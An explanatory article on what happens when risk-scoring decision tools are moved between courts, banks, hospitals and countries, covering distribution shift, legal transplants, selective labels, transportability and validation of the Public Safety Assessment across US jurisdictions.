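# What happens when AI decision tools are used in other legal and cultural systems

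## What exactly moves when a decision tool is taken to another country or court?

A decision tool is a model that gives each person a score, together with the thresholds and rules that turn the score into an action. Courts use these tools to help decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, and hospitals use them to decide which patient a nurse should see first. The model may simply add up a few points or be a large neural network, but either way its makers fitted it to past records of who missed a hearing, stopped repaying a loan or became seriously ill.

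The court, bank, hospital or country that supplied those records is the tool's home setting. Many tools are also used in a new setting, mostly for practical reasons. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to train their own model, so they use a public one or buy one from a vendor. These buyers often cannot rely on the vendor's performance figures, because the figures usually describe another population or task, and results vary widely even between settings that seem similar. General-purpose models, such as large language models, raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a company trains one model and offers it to users in most of the world.

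### The six pieces of a decision tool

A decision tool includes more than its software. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, distinguish the information about a person, the risk score, the category that score puts them in, the decision, the eventual outcome, and the policy under which an institution uses the score. A slightly different division is better suited to describing what moves to another country or court.

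The outcome is the recorded event that the model predicts, such as a missed hearing or a default within two years. The inputs are the facts about a person that the model uses. The fitted model is the formula, with the weights its makers estimated from records in the original country or court. The thresholds are the scores at which a person's treatment changes, and the action is that treatment, such as a refused loan, an assigned bed or a night in jail. The last part is the people and institutions that act, with their budgets, their habits and the laws that bind them.

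Suppose a court builds a tool to predict missed hearings, and a court in another country installs an exact copy. Only the tool's fitted model, and perhaps its thresholds, are software.

| Piece | Home court | New court |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The clerk records a missed hearing when the defendant never arrives | The clerk also records one when the defendant arrives late |
| Inputs | All past convictions | Convictions from the last five years, because the law erases older ones |
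| Fitted model | Fourteen weights | The same fourteen weights |
| Threshold | 30% risk, because the supervision office has places for four defendants in ten | 30% risk, because the manual gives that figure |
| Action | Text-message reminders and a weekly check-in | Jail, because there is no supervision office |
| People and institutions | Judges may ignore the score | Judges must explain in writing why they depart from it |

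The new court runs the same code as the home court but responds differently to the score. It jails a defendant with a score of 30%, whereas the home court would have sent the defendant a text message.

Studies of predictive accuracy typically look at the inputs, the score and the outcome, as Raji and colleagues observe, while other researchers, often in other disciplines, study how judges respond to a score or what detention does to a defendant. A good accuracy result for a moved tool therefore leaves the judges' responses and the effects of detention unexamined.

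### Base rate, calibration, discrimination and threshold

In another invented example, each of the two courts scores a hundred defendants, releases them all and does nothing more, so every defendant could miss a hearing.

| Predicted risk | Home: defendants | Home: missed | Home: observed rate | New: defendants | New: missed | New: observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% | 35 | 8 | 23% |
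| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 45 | 24 | 53% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome. It is 20% in the home court and 40% in the new one. Part of the gap may come from how the clerk counts late arrivals.

Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed rates. The tool is perfectly calibrated in the home court, where four of the twenty people with a predicted risk of 20% missed a hearing. In the new court, eight of the twenty people with the same prediction missed one, so a judge who takes the 20% at face value underestimates the risk by half.

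Discrimination, in the statistical sense, means how well the scores rank people, not prejudice. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve", also written AUROC). It compares every defendant who missed a hearing with every defendant who attended, and gives the share of pairs in which the absentee had the higher score, counting ties as half. The home court has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The absentee had the higher score in 768 of them and the scores were equal in 544, so the AUC is (768 + 272) / 1,600 = 0.65. Random ranking would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The new court's AUC is also exactly 0.65, even though every one of its risk figures is wrong, so checking the ranking alone would not reveal the errors.

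The threshold is the score at which a court changes what it does. If both courts act at 30%, the home court acts on 40 people, 28 of whom would have come to court anyway, and the new court acts on 45, of whom 21 would have come anyway. The new court has fewer false alarms, but in each one it jails a person who needed no supervision at all. It also leaves alone the twenty people with a score of 20%, even though 40% of them actually miss court, well above the 30% risk at which it meant to act. To act on a true risk of 30% or more, it would have to lower the cut-off to a score of 20% and jail 65 people out of a hundred. Its judges might then reasonably ask whether they want this threshold, or this action, at all.

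### The portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls part of this problem the "portability trap", the failure to understand that a solution designed for one social context may mislead, lose accuracy or do harm in another. It is one of five traps the paper describes for designers who try to make algorithms fair while leaving society out of the model.

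They trace the trap to professional training. Programmers learn to value reusable code, and machine learning practitioners sort problems by mathematical form. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default and who will make a bad employee are all "binary classification", so one algorithm seems to work for all of them. But the harm from an error varies. A false alarm in a first screening of job applicants means a little extra work for the employer, while in a criminal court it can keep someone locked up.

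They then argue that designers face a trade-off. If a designer takes the criticism seriously, studies how judges in one court use scores, and builds that behavior into the system along with assumptions and a definition of fairness that suit the place, the system will fit that court but, for the same reason, no longer fit others. For example, a vendor may guarantee that, with certain thresholds, the difference in treatment between racial groups will stay below some percentage. This guarantee depends on judges following the thresholds. If they follow them only sometimes, or override them more often for one group, the guarantee weakens or fails, and judges in other courts will override them in their own way.

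Selbst and colleagues add that the trap can occur within one country, because two courts there can differ enough in their concerns about fairness. They also doubt that statistics alone can solve the problem. Methods for adapting a model to new data treat a change of context as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, meaning how often each combination occurs. In the invented example, such a method could correct the new court's 20% to 40%, but it could not supply a supervision office.

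The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't test a tool in a new country or court, so it doesn't show how often transfers fail. Its argument is also stronger on fairness than on accuracy, since it doesn't rule out that a tool could rank people well, and even predict the right rates, in a court its makers never saw.

### The debate on legal transplants

Lawyers have argued about a similar problem for much longer. A legal transplant is a rule or institution that one legal system takes from another. According to Graziadei, transplants became a major topic of comparative law in the last three decades of the twentieth century. The early debate did not consider software, so we can only infer what its views imply for decision tools.

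*Legal Transplants*, by the legal historian Watson and first published in 1974, starts from the paradox that transplants are "overwhelmingly common and important" even though people speak of law as the spirit of a nation. His cases run from rules about goring oxen in the ancient Near East to Roman law in Scotland and English law in New Zealand. One set of rules on the property of married couples went from the Visigoths to Spain, then to California and on to other western states. Watson concludes that law is not closely tied to society, and that lawyers borrow because they argue from authority and would rather cite a rule than invent one. He argues that borrowing happens constantly and shapes the resulting law, but he does not claim that a borrowed rule works exactly as it did at home.

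If Watson is right, decision tools should spread widely and easily, and prestige or convenience should influence the choice of tool more than fit does. Later evidence supports the second prediction. In *Contemporary Legal Transplants*, Spamann (2010) found that treatises and reform projects in corporate law still draw, often exclusively, on the leading countries of their own legal family (common law or civil law). A court might likewise choose a risk tool from the countries it usually looks to.

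Kahn-Freund (1974), in *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, placed legal rules somewhere between a carburetor, which works in another car if it is fitted properly, and a kidney, which a new body may reject. He wanted a test for where a given rule lies between the two. Montesquieu had tied a country's laws to conditions including its climate, religion and customs. Kahn-Freund thought that industrial life had made most of these conditions much alike in developed countries, while their politics had grown apart. He therefore argued that lawmakers should ask how far a foreign rule depends on a distribution of power that their own country does not share, whether among the branches of government or among organized groups such as unions, businesses and churches.

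Kahn-Freund expected the least resistance in trade and transport, and the most in family law, inheritance and criminal justice, although he noted that divorce law had lately spread between countries with surprising speed. By this test, credit scores should travel better than scores for defendants, and within any one tool, the fitted model should transfer more easily than the way people act on it. But commercial rules can also meet resistance. Britain accepted international rules on bills of lading, the documents that accompany sea cargo, but refused them on bills of exchange and cheques, which Kahn-Freund attributed to the ideology and power of the legal profession. To predict whether a court will accept a risk score, it would help to know which judges, prosecutors or bail companies stand to lose by it.

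In *A impossibilidade de "transplantes jurídicos"*, the Portuguese version of a 1997 article, Legrand argues that legal transplants are impossible. He holds that a rule consists of both its words and the meaning a community of interpreters gives them, which depends on their language, schooling and legal tradition. When the words cross a border, new interpreters give them a new meaning, and the result is a different rule. His example is an English decision that introduced a separate procedure for public-law cases. French law had long made a similar distinction, but it rested on institutions that England lacked, and English lawyers turned it into something different.

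In Legrand's argument, the tool's fourteen weights would correspond to the words of a legal rule. The new judges would interpret "high risk", "missed hearing" and "30%" through their own practice, so the tool would be different even if every weight were copied exactly. A court can test whether people with a score of 30% miss three hearings in ten, but it is harder to measure what its judges understand by the number. Legrand concedes that, in one of his main historical comparisons, he asserts the difference before there is empirical proof of it.

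Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, develops this criticism by asking why so many transfers between Western countries went quickly and smoothly if meaning cannot travel. He also thinks Kahn-Freund focuses too much on politics, since law can depend just as closely on the economy, technology or health care. He proposes replacing the word "transplant" with "irritant", because a foreign rule sets off changes in the host system that then change the rule itself, rather than simply being accepted or rejected. When a European directive brought the continental principle of good faith into British contract law, Teubner predicted that English judges would apply it case by case, through familiar relationships such as landlord and tenant, rather than copy the abstract doctrines that German courts and professors had built on it. He expected that a directive meant to unify European law would therefore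 create new differences.

This is perhaps the most awkward prediction for a decision tool, because it concerns what happens after installation. Defense lawyers may start to contest the inputs, and clerks may become more or less careful about what they record. The court may fund a supervision office, and fewer people may miss their hearings. The records would then no longer resemble those from the first month, and a test done before the launch would no longer describe the court. Two courts with the same software could become less alike. Works that still defend the idea that borrowers rework what they borrow include Max Planck Law's *Do Legal Theories Travel Freely?* (2026), which compares the process to digestion.

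These authors all argue mainly from selected examples. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) instead uses data on 49 countries, divided into ten "origins", which developed their formal legal order largely by themselves, and 39 transplants. It classes a transplant as receptive if the country adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its population already knew the law's basic principles. Japan counts as a case of adaptation because it studied French and German models at length and left room for local custom. Colombia, by contrast, adopted a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. The outcome measured was "legality", an index built from ratings from 1980 to 1995 of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts.

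Receptive transplants' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of origins. The 28 unreceptive transplants scored about 70% of a standard deviation lower, a larger gap than the one associated with having French rather than English law (48%). How a country received its law thus seemed to matter more than whose law it was. But 18 of the 21 origins and receptive transplants belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compared with only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants. The analysis adjusts for membership, but with so few exceptions it can hardly separate receptiveness from everything else those countries share. Several populations were also "familiar" with English law because English settlers had brought it with them and taken power from the people already there.

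If the pattern carries over to decision tools, the reputation of the vendor or the home court should matter less than how the receiving country or court handles the tool when it arrives. For Berkowitz and colleagues, adaptation requires at least an informed choice among alternatives, so a court that compared several tools on its own cases and then kept one unchanged would count as receptive. The court in the invented example would not, because it took its threshold from the manual.

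## Why do predictions go wrong in a new place?

In the invented example, the tool ranked defendants as well in the new court as in the home court, but all its risk figures for the new court were too low. Statisticians call the general problem distribution shift, meaning any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. A court can correct for some kinds of shift from its own files before any case has ended, but for others it must wait to see how the cases turn out.

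### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution, P(X,Y), is the product of two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X)

P(X) describes how common each set of recorded facts, X, is among the people who come before the court, the bank or the nurse. P(Y|X) is the probability that a person with those facts has the outcome, Y. A risk score estimates P(Y|X) using records from the place where the tool was developed.

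In a covariate shift, the mix of cases, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome for a given kind of case, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose a lender opens a branch in a university town. The applicants are younger and earn less than those at its existing branches, but people of the same age, income and debts default equally often in both places. The new branch will refuse more people, but the predictions can still be right. They may be wrong for kinds of people who were rare in the original data, because a model fitted to only a dozen 24-year-olds was never reliable for that age group.

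In a label shift, how common each outcome is, P(Y), changes, while the pattern of facts among people who share an outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a model that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. In its training data 0.1% of patients have the disease, but one January it flags 5% of patients. An outbreak has made pneumonia more common, though the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before.

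Concept shift means that P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the recorded facts, changes. A defendant whose file shows two old convictions and no job might have a 15% chance of missing a hearing in a city where the tram stops at the courthouse, while a defendant with an identical file might have a 35% chance in a county where the only bus leaves at six in the morning.

These textbook classes overlap. During an outbreak a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, so a label shift also changes P(Y|X), but by an amount that anyone can calculate from the old and new base rates. The two invented courts differ by a label shift. In both, 60% of the people who missed a hearing had a score of 30%, compared with 35% of those who attended. The shares at the lower scores also match across the courts, so the AUC was the same in both.

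### One test at two base rates

A change in the base rate also changes how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose two places each use the same test on 1,000 people. The test has 80% sensitivity, meaning it flags 80% of the people who have the outcome, and 80% specificity, meaning it clears 80% of those who don't.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 200 | 50 |
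| Correct alarms | 160 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 800 | 950 |
| False alarms | 160 | 190 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 160 / 320 = 50% | 40 / 230 = 17% |

Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of the people who have the outcome and 20% of those who don't. If the base rate is b, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)). Half the alarms are correct in a place where the base rate is 20%, but about five in six are false in a second place where it is 5%. To get back to 50% there, the test would have to keep its sensitivity and cut its false alarms from 20% of the people without the outcome to about 4%. An all-clear is more reliable in the second place, where 1.3% of the people the test clears have the outcome, compared with 5.9% in the first.

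A change in base rates can also break some fairness properties while leaving others intact. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study a label shift that affects some groups more than others. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 20% at home, but one of them has a base rate of 5% in the new place. The test's error rates are still the same in each group, so it still satisfies equalized odds. But it now flags 32% of one group and 23% of the other, which breaks demographic parity, the requirement to flag equal shares of each group. Its flags are correct half the time in the first group and a sixth of the time in the second, so predictive parity fails too. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, apart from special cases, a useful classifier with fixed thresholds cannot meet demographic parity under two different sets of base rates. If only the base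 rates differ, a vendor's guarantee of equal error rates would be safer to rely on abroad than a guarantee of equal flagging rates.

### What a court can learn before it has outcomes

A covariate shift is the easiest kind to detect, because the new court or hospital can compare its own files with a description of the records used to build the model. A hospital in Vietnam that receives a British model, for instance, can check whether its patients are younger. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a 2025 thesis, offers a more refined detector that compares places by how a model uses each person's inputs. In tests with a model trained on Californian census records from 2014, the detector gave a stronger signal for Puerto Rico than for the mainland states, with citizenship as a key factor. Such a signal shows that the people differ, but does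 not by itself show that the predictions are wrong.

If P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given a person's recorded traits, is the same in both places, refitting the model on the home records with more weight on the kinds of people who are common in the new place can correct its predictions. This fails for kinds of people who never appear in the home records.

A label shift is also repairable without local outcomes, and the invented courts show how. The new court knows only that 45% of its defendants have a score of 30%. From the home records it knows that this score goes to 60% of people who miss a hearing and 35% of people who attend. If b is the new base rate, then

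0.60b + 0.35(1 − b) = 0.45

and b is 0.40, the true figure. The court can then multiply the odds behind each score by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, (0.40/0.60) / (0.20/0.80), or about 2.67. Scores of 10%, 20% and 30% become 23%, 40% and 53%, exactly the rates that the court would later observe. This is a simple form of recalibration. Lipton and colleagues prove that a general version of the method works even with a biased or badly calibrated model, as long as the home data include every outcome and the model's predictions differ enough between outcomes.

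The calculation assumes a label shift, but the court cannot confirm this from the scores. If the new court differs by a covariate shift instead, the original risk figures are still right, and its 35, 20 and 45 defendants would miss 3.5 + 4 + 13.5 = 21 hearings. The same hundred scores therefore fit a base rate of either 40% or 21%, and the court can only distinguish between them by waiting for some hearings to take place.

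*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that may return more than one answer when unsure, such as "will attend or will miss". The answers should include the true one for, say, 90% of the people in each outcome class. A tool can always achieve this by giving every possible answer for everyone, but that is useless. The paper proves that if the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed in any way, a court cannot use local files without outcomes, however many it has, to work out how small the sets of answers can safely be. This is a worst-case result, and guarantees remain possible if the court has good reason to assume a covariate or label shift.

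They propose auditing local cases with known outcomes. For two outcome classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least 42 people from each class to give an informative threshold. If 5% of patients have the outcome, a hospital would have to follow about 840 patients to find 42 who do. Halving the error in the threshold takes roughly four times as many cases.

### One word for several events

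In practice, the outcome Y is an entry that a clerk, a loan officer or a nurse makes under local rules. It may therefore record different events in the two places, although the reasoning so far assumes they are the same.

American courts have no standard definition of a missed court date, according to the R Street Institute's *Addressing Court No-Shows Effectively*. Some states, including Mississippi and South Dakota, count every time a person is not in court when scheduled. If a defendant misses five dates in one case, some courts record five failures and others record one, according to the web page *failures to appear*. The Prison Policy Initiative's *High stakes mistakes* found that only about a third of jurisdictions allow any grace period before a person faces consequences, while over two-thirds leave room, at least on paper, to consider circumstances and intent. Many pretrial tools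 also give heavy weight to earlier missed dates. A court's definition can therefore affect a score in two ways, by changing the outcome the tool was built to predict and by changing the record of the person being scored.

Courts also choose whose absence to treat as the problem. *Systemic Failure to Appear in Court* reports that in Philadelphia between 2010 and 2020, defendants missed a hearing in 19% of cases, while an essential witness or private attorney missed at least one hearing in 53% of cases. A tool that predicts only the defendant's absence leaves out the more common absences of witnesses and private attorneys.

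Models of reoffending often use new arrests to stand in for new crimes. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites research that found racial disparities in arrests even for offenses that different groups commit at similar rates. A model can therefore be accurate about arrests but inaccurate about crime. In a new city, its measured accuracy could fall because the police patrol different areas, even if people behave the same way. It could also hold up because the police there have the same habits.

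What counts as an outcome also varies in credit and medicine. One bank may record a default after 90 days in arrears and another when it sells the debt. A hospital with no free beds may send home a patient whom another would admit. Sometimes the outcome is a legal decision. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of food stamps, which American states grant under different eligibility rules. Two identical households can have different outcomes because they live in different states.

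Even a fixed sum of money can be a misleading threshold for predictions. More than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness used a dataset called UCI Adult, which is used to predict whether someone in the United States in 1994 earned over $50,000. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the data to their source and found that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of all incomes, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned more than that, so a model could be right about most of them by almost always predicting "no". A standard model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. When Ding and colleagues changed the threshold, the size of the fairness violations changed, and so did the effect of the usual remedies.

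Statistically, a change in how an outcome is defined looks like a concept shift, and local outcomes would reveal it. But refitting the model doesn't ensure that users understand what it now predicts. If a court counts lateness as "failure to appear", a refitted model would predict lateness very well, but a judge who reads that label might still picture someone leaving town.

### People whose outcomes nobody saw

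The home institution's own decisions also leave gaps in its records of outcomes. A court learns whether a defendant would come to a hearing only if it releases the defendant beforehand. Liu and colleagues note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that banks never see whether the people they refused loans would have repaid them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

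A risk estimate can be wrong in a new court even when the defendants are the same, because it may depend on how the original judge chose whom to release. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, but only half have a relative who will drive them to court. If released, 10% of those with a driver would miss their hearing, compared with 40% of the others. The original judge asks about transport, which no form records, and releases only the defendants with a driver. The court's records then show a 10% risk for this kind of file. When a new court with the same mix of defendants releases all of them, 25% miss their hearing.

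No one could have found the mistake from the home records alone. They show 50 missed hearings among the 500 released defendants and nothing about the other 500, so the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this problem for cases where judges see information that isn't in the data, and for some measures of error it can give only a range. To get a single answer, an analyst must assume that people of every kind had some chance of release. The analyst must also assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, release was unrelated to the outcome, which is false in the example.

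*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) shows how much depends on such assumptions in real data, using 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from January 2016 to June 2020. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear in court, but only 0.01% of those denied bail did, usually because of an escape or a death. The raw records therefore make detained defendants look much more reliable than the others.

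The researchers trained three types of model, each with five ways of handling detained defendants, whose outcomes were missing. The first assumed that all of them would have come to court, and the second that none would. The third left them out, and the fourth gave extra weight to released defendants who resembled them. The fifth filled in each missing outcome from the 52 most similar cases with a known outcome. The choice of method changed the predicted risks, sometimes by more than the choice of model did. Yet the 15 combinations performed almost equally in cases with known outcomes, scoring between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A buyer comparing their measured performance would have had little reason to prefer one, and the records cannot be used to test any of the five assumptions.

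Medical researchers have long called this problem verification bias. Doctors establish a definite diagnosis only for patients they send for the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models that detect acute heart disease from electrocardiograms, notes that who gets tested depends on the patient, the clinician and the available resources. The new hospital will also lack definite diagnoses for the patients it doesn't test. If it can afford to test only its sickest patients, a local validation will show only how well the model works for them.

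### Transportability

Researchers cannot tell from the data alone why two places differ, so they have to bring in reasons from outside it. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) offer a way to write those reasons down and work out what follows. They call a finding transportable if researchers can compute what it would be in the new population by combining the original experiment, ordinary observations from both places and stated assumptions about where the two differ.

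In one example, a researcher wants to apply the results of a treatment trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older. A diagram of the problem has three circles, for age, treatment and recovery. Arrows run from age to treatment, because older people seek it more often, and from both age and treatment to recovery. A small square with an arrow into age marks where the two cities differ. No square points at recovery, which represents the important assumption that people of the same age respond to the treatment alike in both cities.

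The researcher can then average the effects found for each age group in Los Angeles, weighting them by New York's mix of ages. If the treatment cures 10% of the young and 30% of the old, and the old make up 30% of Los Angeles and 60% of New York, it will cure 16% of people in Los Angeles and 22% in New York.

Suppose that nobody recorded age, and the researchers have only a measure of language skill, which is correlated with age but has no effect on recovery. The two cities differ in this measure. The Los Angeles result applies as it stands if New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier in life and are no older, but not if they are older. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, so more data of the same kind would not help. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over to a new place depends on causes and cannot be determined from statistics alone.

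Transportability theory deals with the effects of actions, which a risk score doesn't measure. A court that buys a tool needs to know both the risks and the effects. Suppose it wants to know whether text-message reminders will work as well as they did in the home court. On a causal diagram, it could draw a square pointing to each variable that may differ between the two courts: age, distance from the courthouse, and, if its clerk counts late arrivals as missed hearings, the missed hearing itself. If only age and distance differ, the court can reweight the home results to match its own population, provided that both courts recorded those variables. If missed hearings are also counted differently, reweighting isn't enough, because the home court never measured the effect of reminders on lateness.

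A buyer may not know enough to draw the diagram, and a square may be missing by mistake. But the diagram lets other people see the assumption and dispute it. Pearl and Bareinboim write that researchers usually prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

### Models moved between US states

Much of the evidence on how often each kind of shift occurs comes from the American census. Ding and colleagues built new datasets from a large annual survey, with five prediction tasks, including income, employment and public health insurance. The data cover all fifty states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. The researchers trained a model to predict income in one state and tested it on the other 49. Accuracy and demographic parity both varied widely, and either could improve or worsen when the model moved to a new state.

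They then adjusted each model to meet demographic parity between Black and white people in its own state, but the adjusted model could fail to meet it in other states. Using a model in a later year caused fewer problems than using it in another state. A national model from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018, and its fairness measures barely changed. Training and adjusting a separate model for each state raised overall accuracy to 80.2%, from 79.2% for one national model with one adjustment. The gap between the groups was close to zero in both cases.

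Fairness based on error rates should do better if Asiaee and Aryan's condition holds. A September 2026 follow-up, *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, suggests that the condition may often fail in these data. It trained income models on 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states. In all 11, two standard methods for equalizing error rates left a larger disparity than the target allowed. A new method designed for stability came closest to the target, and its results varied least with the states' racial makeup. Some of the excess disparity may already have existed in California, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using the models in other states.

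Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), used the census tasks and records of traffic accidents and taxi rides to study what had changed when accuracy fell. To separate the causes, they compared accuracy in the two places on the kinds of cases that are common in both. A loss of accuracy among these shared cases must come from a change in P(Y|X), the way outcomes depend on the features of a case. The rest comes from a change in P(X), the mix of cases.

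| Move | Task | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York to Bogotá | Taxi rides | 16.1 | 100% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California to Oregon | Traffic accidents | 21.6 | 60% |
| 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |

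In 169 pairs of places or periods, performance fell by more than eight points. Most of that loss came from a change in how outcomes relate to the inputs, P(Y|X), in 80% of the pairs according to the paper's introduction and 87% according to its main analysis. Because these pairs were chosen for their large losses, the percentages don't measure how often models fail in a new place. Some other comparisons showed little loss. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in several common fairness datasets and tested them on the smallest, the models did nearly as well as models trained on the smallest group.

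The researchers also plotted the accuracy of thousands of model versions in California and Puerto Rico. Accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. When they created an artificial covariate shift by training mostly on younger Californians and testing mostly on older ones, accuracy on the training population explained 84% of the variation. A buyer who chooses the tool with the best reported accuracy may therefore get only ordinary performance after a move that changes how outcomes depend on the inputs, or P(Y|X).

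Later work has largely confirmed the pattern. In the 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common kind, and algorithms designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. Even a single average is hard to transfer between states. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tested ways to estimate the share of people in a state who earn over $50,000 with the help of data from other states. Its new methods beat older ones, but for several states, including California and New York, their error margins still excluded the true share too often.

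Predictions probably go wrong in a new place because the records lack relevant information. Liu and colleagues suspect unrecorded economic and political conditions, such as the local job market, which vary from place to place. Reddy and colleagues show that if a hidden factor of this kind influences both the inputs and the outcome, covariate, label and concept shift can all occur at once, and a model may even learn that an input lowers the risk when it raises the risk within every place. An earlier study of 16 datasets found that models using all available inputs predicted better, both where they were trained and in new settings, than models using only the inputs that cause the outcome, even though causes might be expected to work the same way everywhere. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to non-causal inputs, which can stand in for the missing factor.

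A buyer can also look for the people whose outcomes have changed. For the move to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues fitted a separate income model to each place and searched for the groups whose predictions differed most between the two models. These were college graduates in management, business and education, so a local agency with money to check only 250 cases could start with them.

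## Do American pretrial risk scores keep their meaning from one court to the next?

Researchers moved the census models across state lines only in experiments, but American courts have done much the same with a real decision tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, developed the PSA for use in many kinds of court. It draws on about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a project that works with courts on pretrial practice. Courts from Oregon to Kentucky now apply the same formula, and a number of them have had it tested on their own defendants.

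### Nine facts about a defendant

The PSA estimates how likely a defendant released before trial is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. It also flags defendants whose risk of arrest for violence seems high. According to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, the formula uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, switched to the PSA in June 2023 because staff can fill it in from existing databases. Its previous tool required staff to ask each person in jail three questions, which limited how many people they could assess.

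| Fact on record | Points: missed hearing | Points: new arrest | Points: violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge was pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| Earlier felony conviction | counted in the row above | 1 | counted in the row above |
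| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

Suppose the police arrest a 30-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one old misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a hearing last year. On the PSA's scale for missed hearings, those three facts give him 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points out of a possible 7. The PSA then sorts people into six groups. No points means group 1, one point group 2, two points group 3, three or four points group 4, five or six points group 5, and seven points group 6, so he is in group 4. On the scale for new arrests, the same facts give him 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points out of 13, which also puts him in group 4. He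 gets two points for violence and isn't flagged, because the flag requires four.

### What group 4 means in different places

The PSA gives a court a group number, not a percentage. To find out what group 4 means, researchers have to count how many people in it missed a hearing.

*Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) covers 7,077 people in Multnomah County. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) covers 10,872 felony cases from New Mexico's First and Thirteenth Judicial Districts. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) covers 22,387 felony cases from a different New Mexico district, where Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, has used the PSA since 2017. *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe) covers 9,881 cases in that city. It also gives rates from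 a national sample of about 500,000 past cases that Arnold Ventures used to check the tool before its launch.

| Group | National sample | Multnomah County | Two New Mexico districts | Bernalillo County | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 10.8% | 34% |
| 2 | 15% | 25.5% | 16.8% | 15.5% | 44% |
| 3 | 20% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 23.7% | 51% |
| 4 | 31% | 35.3% | 36.7% | 30.4% | 60% |
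| 5 | 35% | 43.6% | 50.0% | 37.6% | 69% |
| 6 | 40% | 43.2% | 51.5% | 45.3% | 66% |
| AUC | – | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.664 | 0.63 |

The share of people who missed a hearing rises with each step up in risk group, except at the last step in Multnomah County and San Francisco, where the top group is small. But the rates differ a great deal between courts. About 30% of people with the shoplifter's score missed a hearing in Albuquerque, compared with 60% in San Francisco. San Francisco's lowest-risk group missed hearings more often than group 4 did in the national sample.

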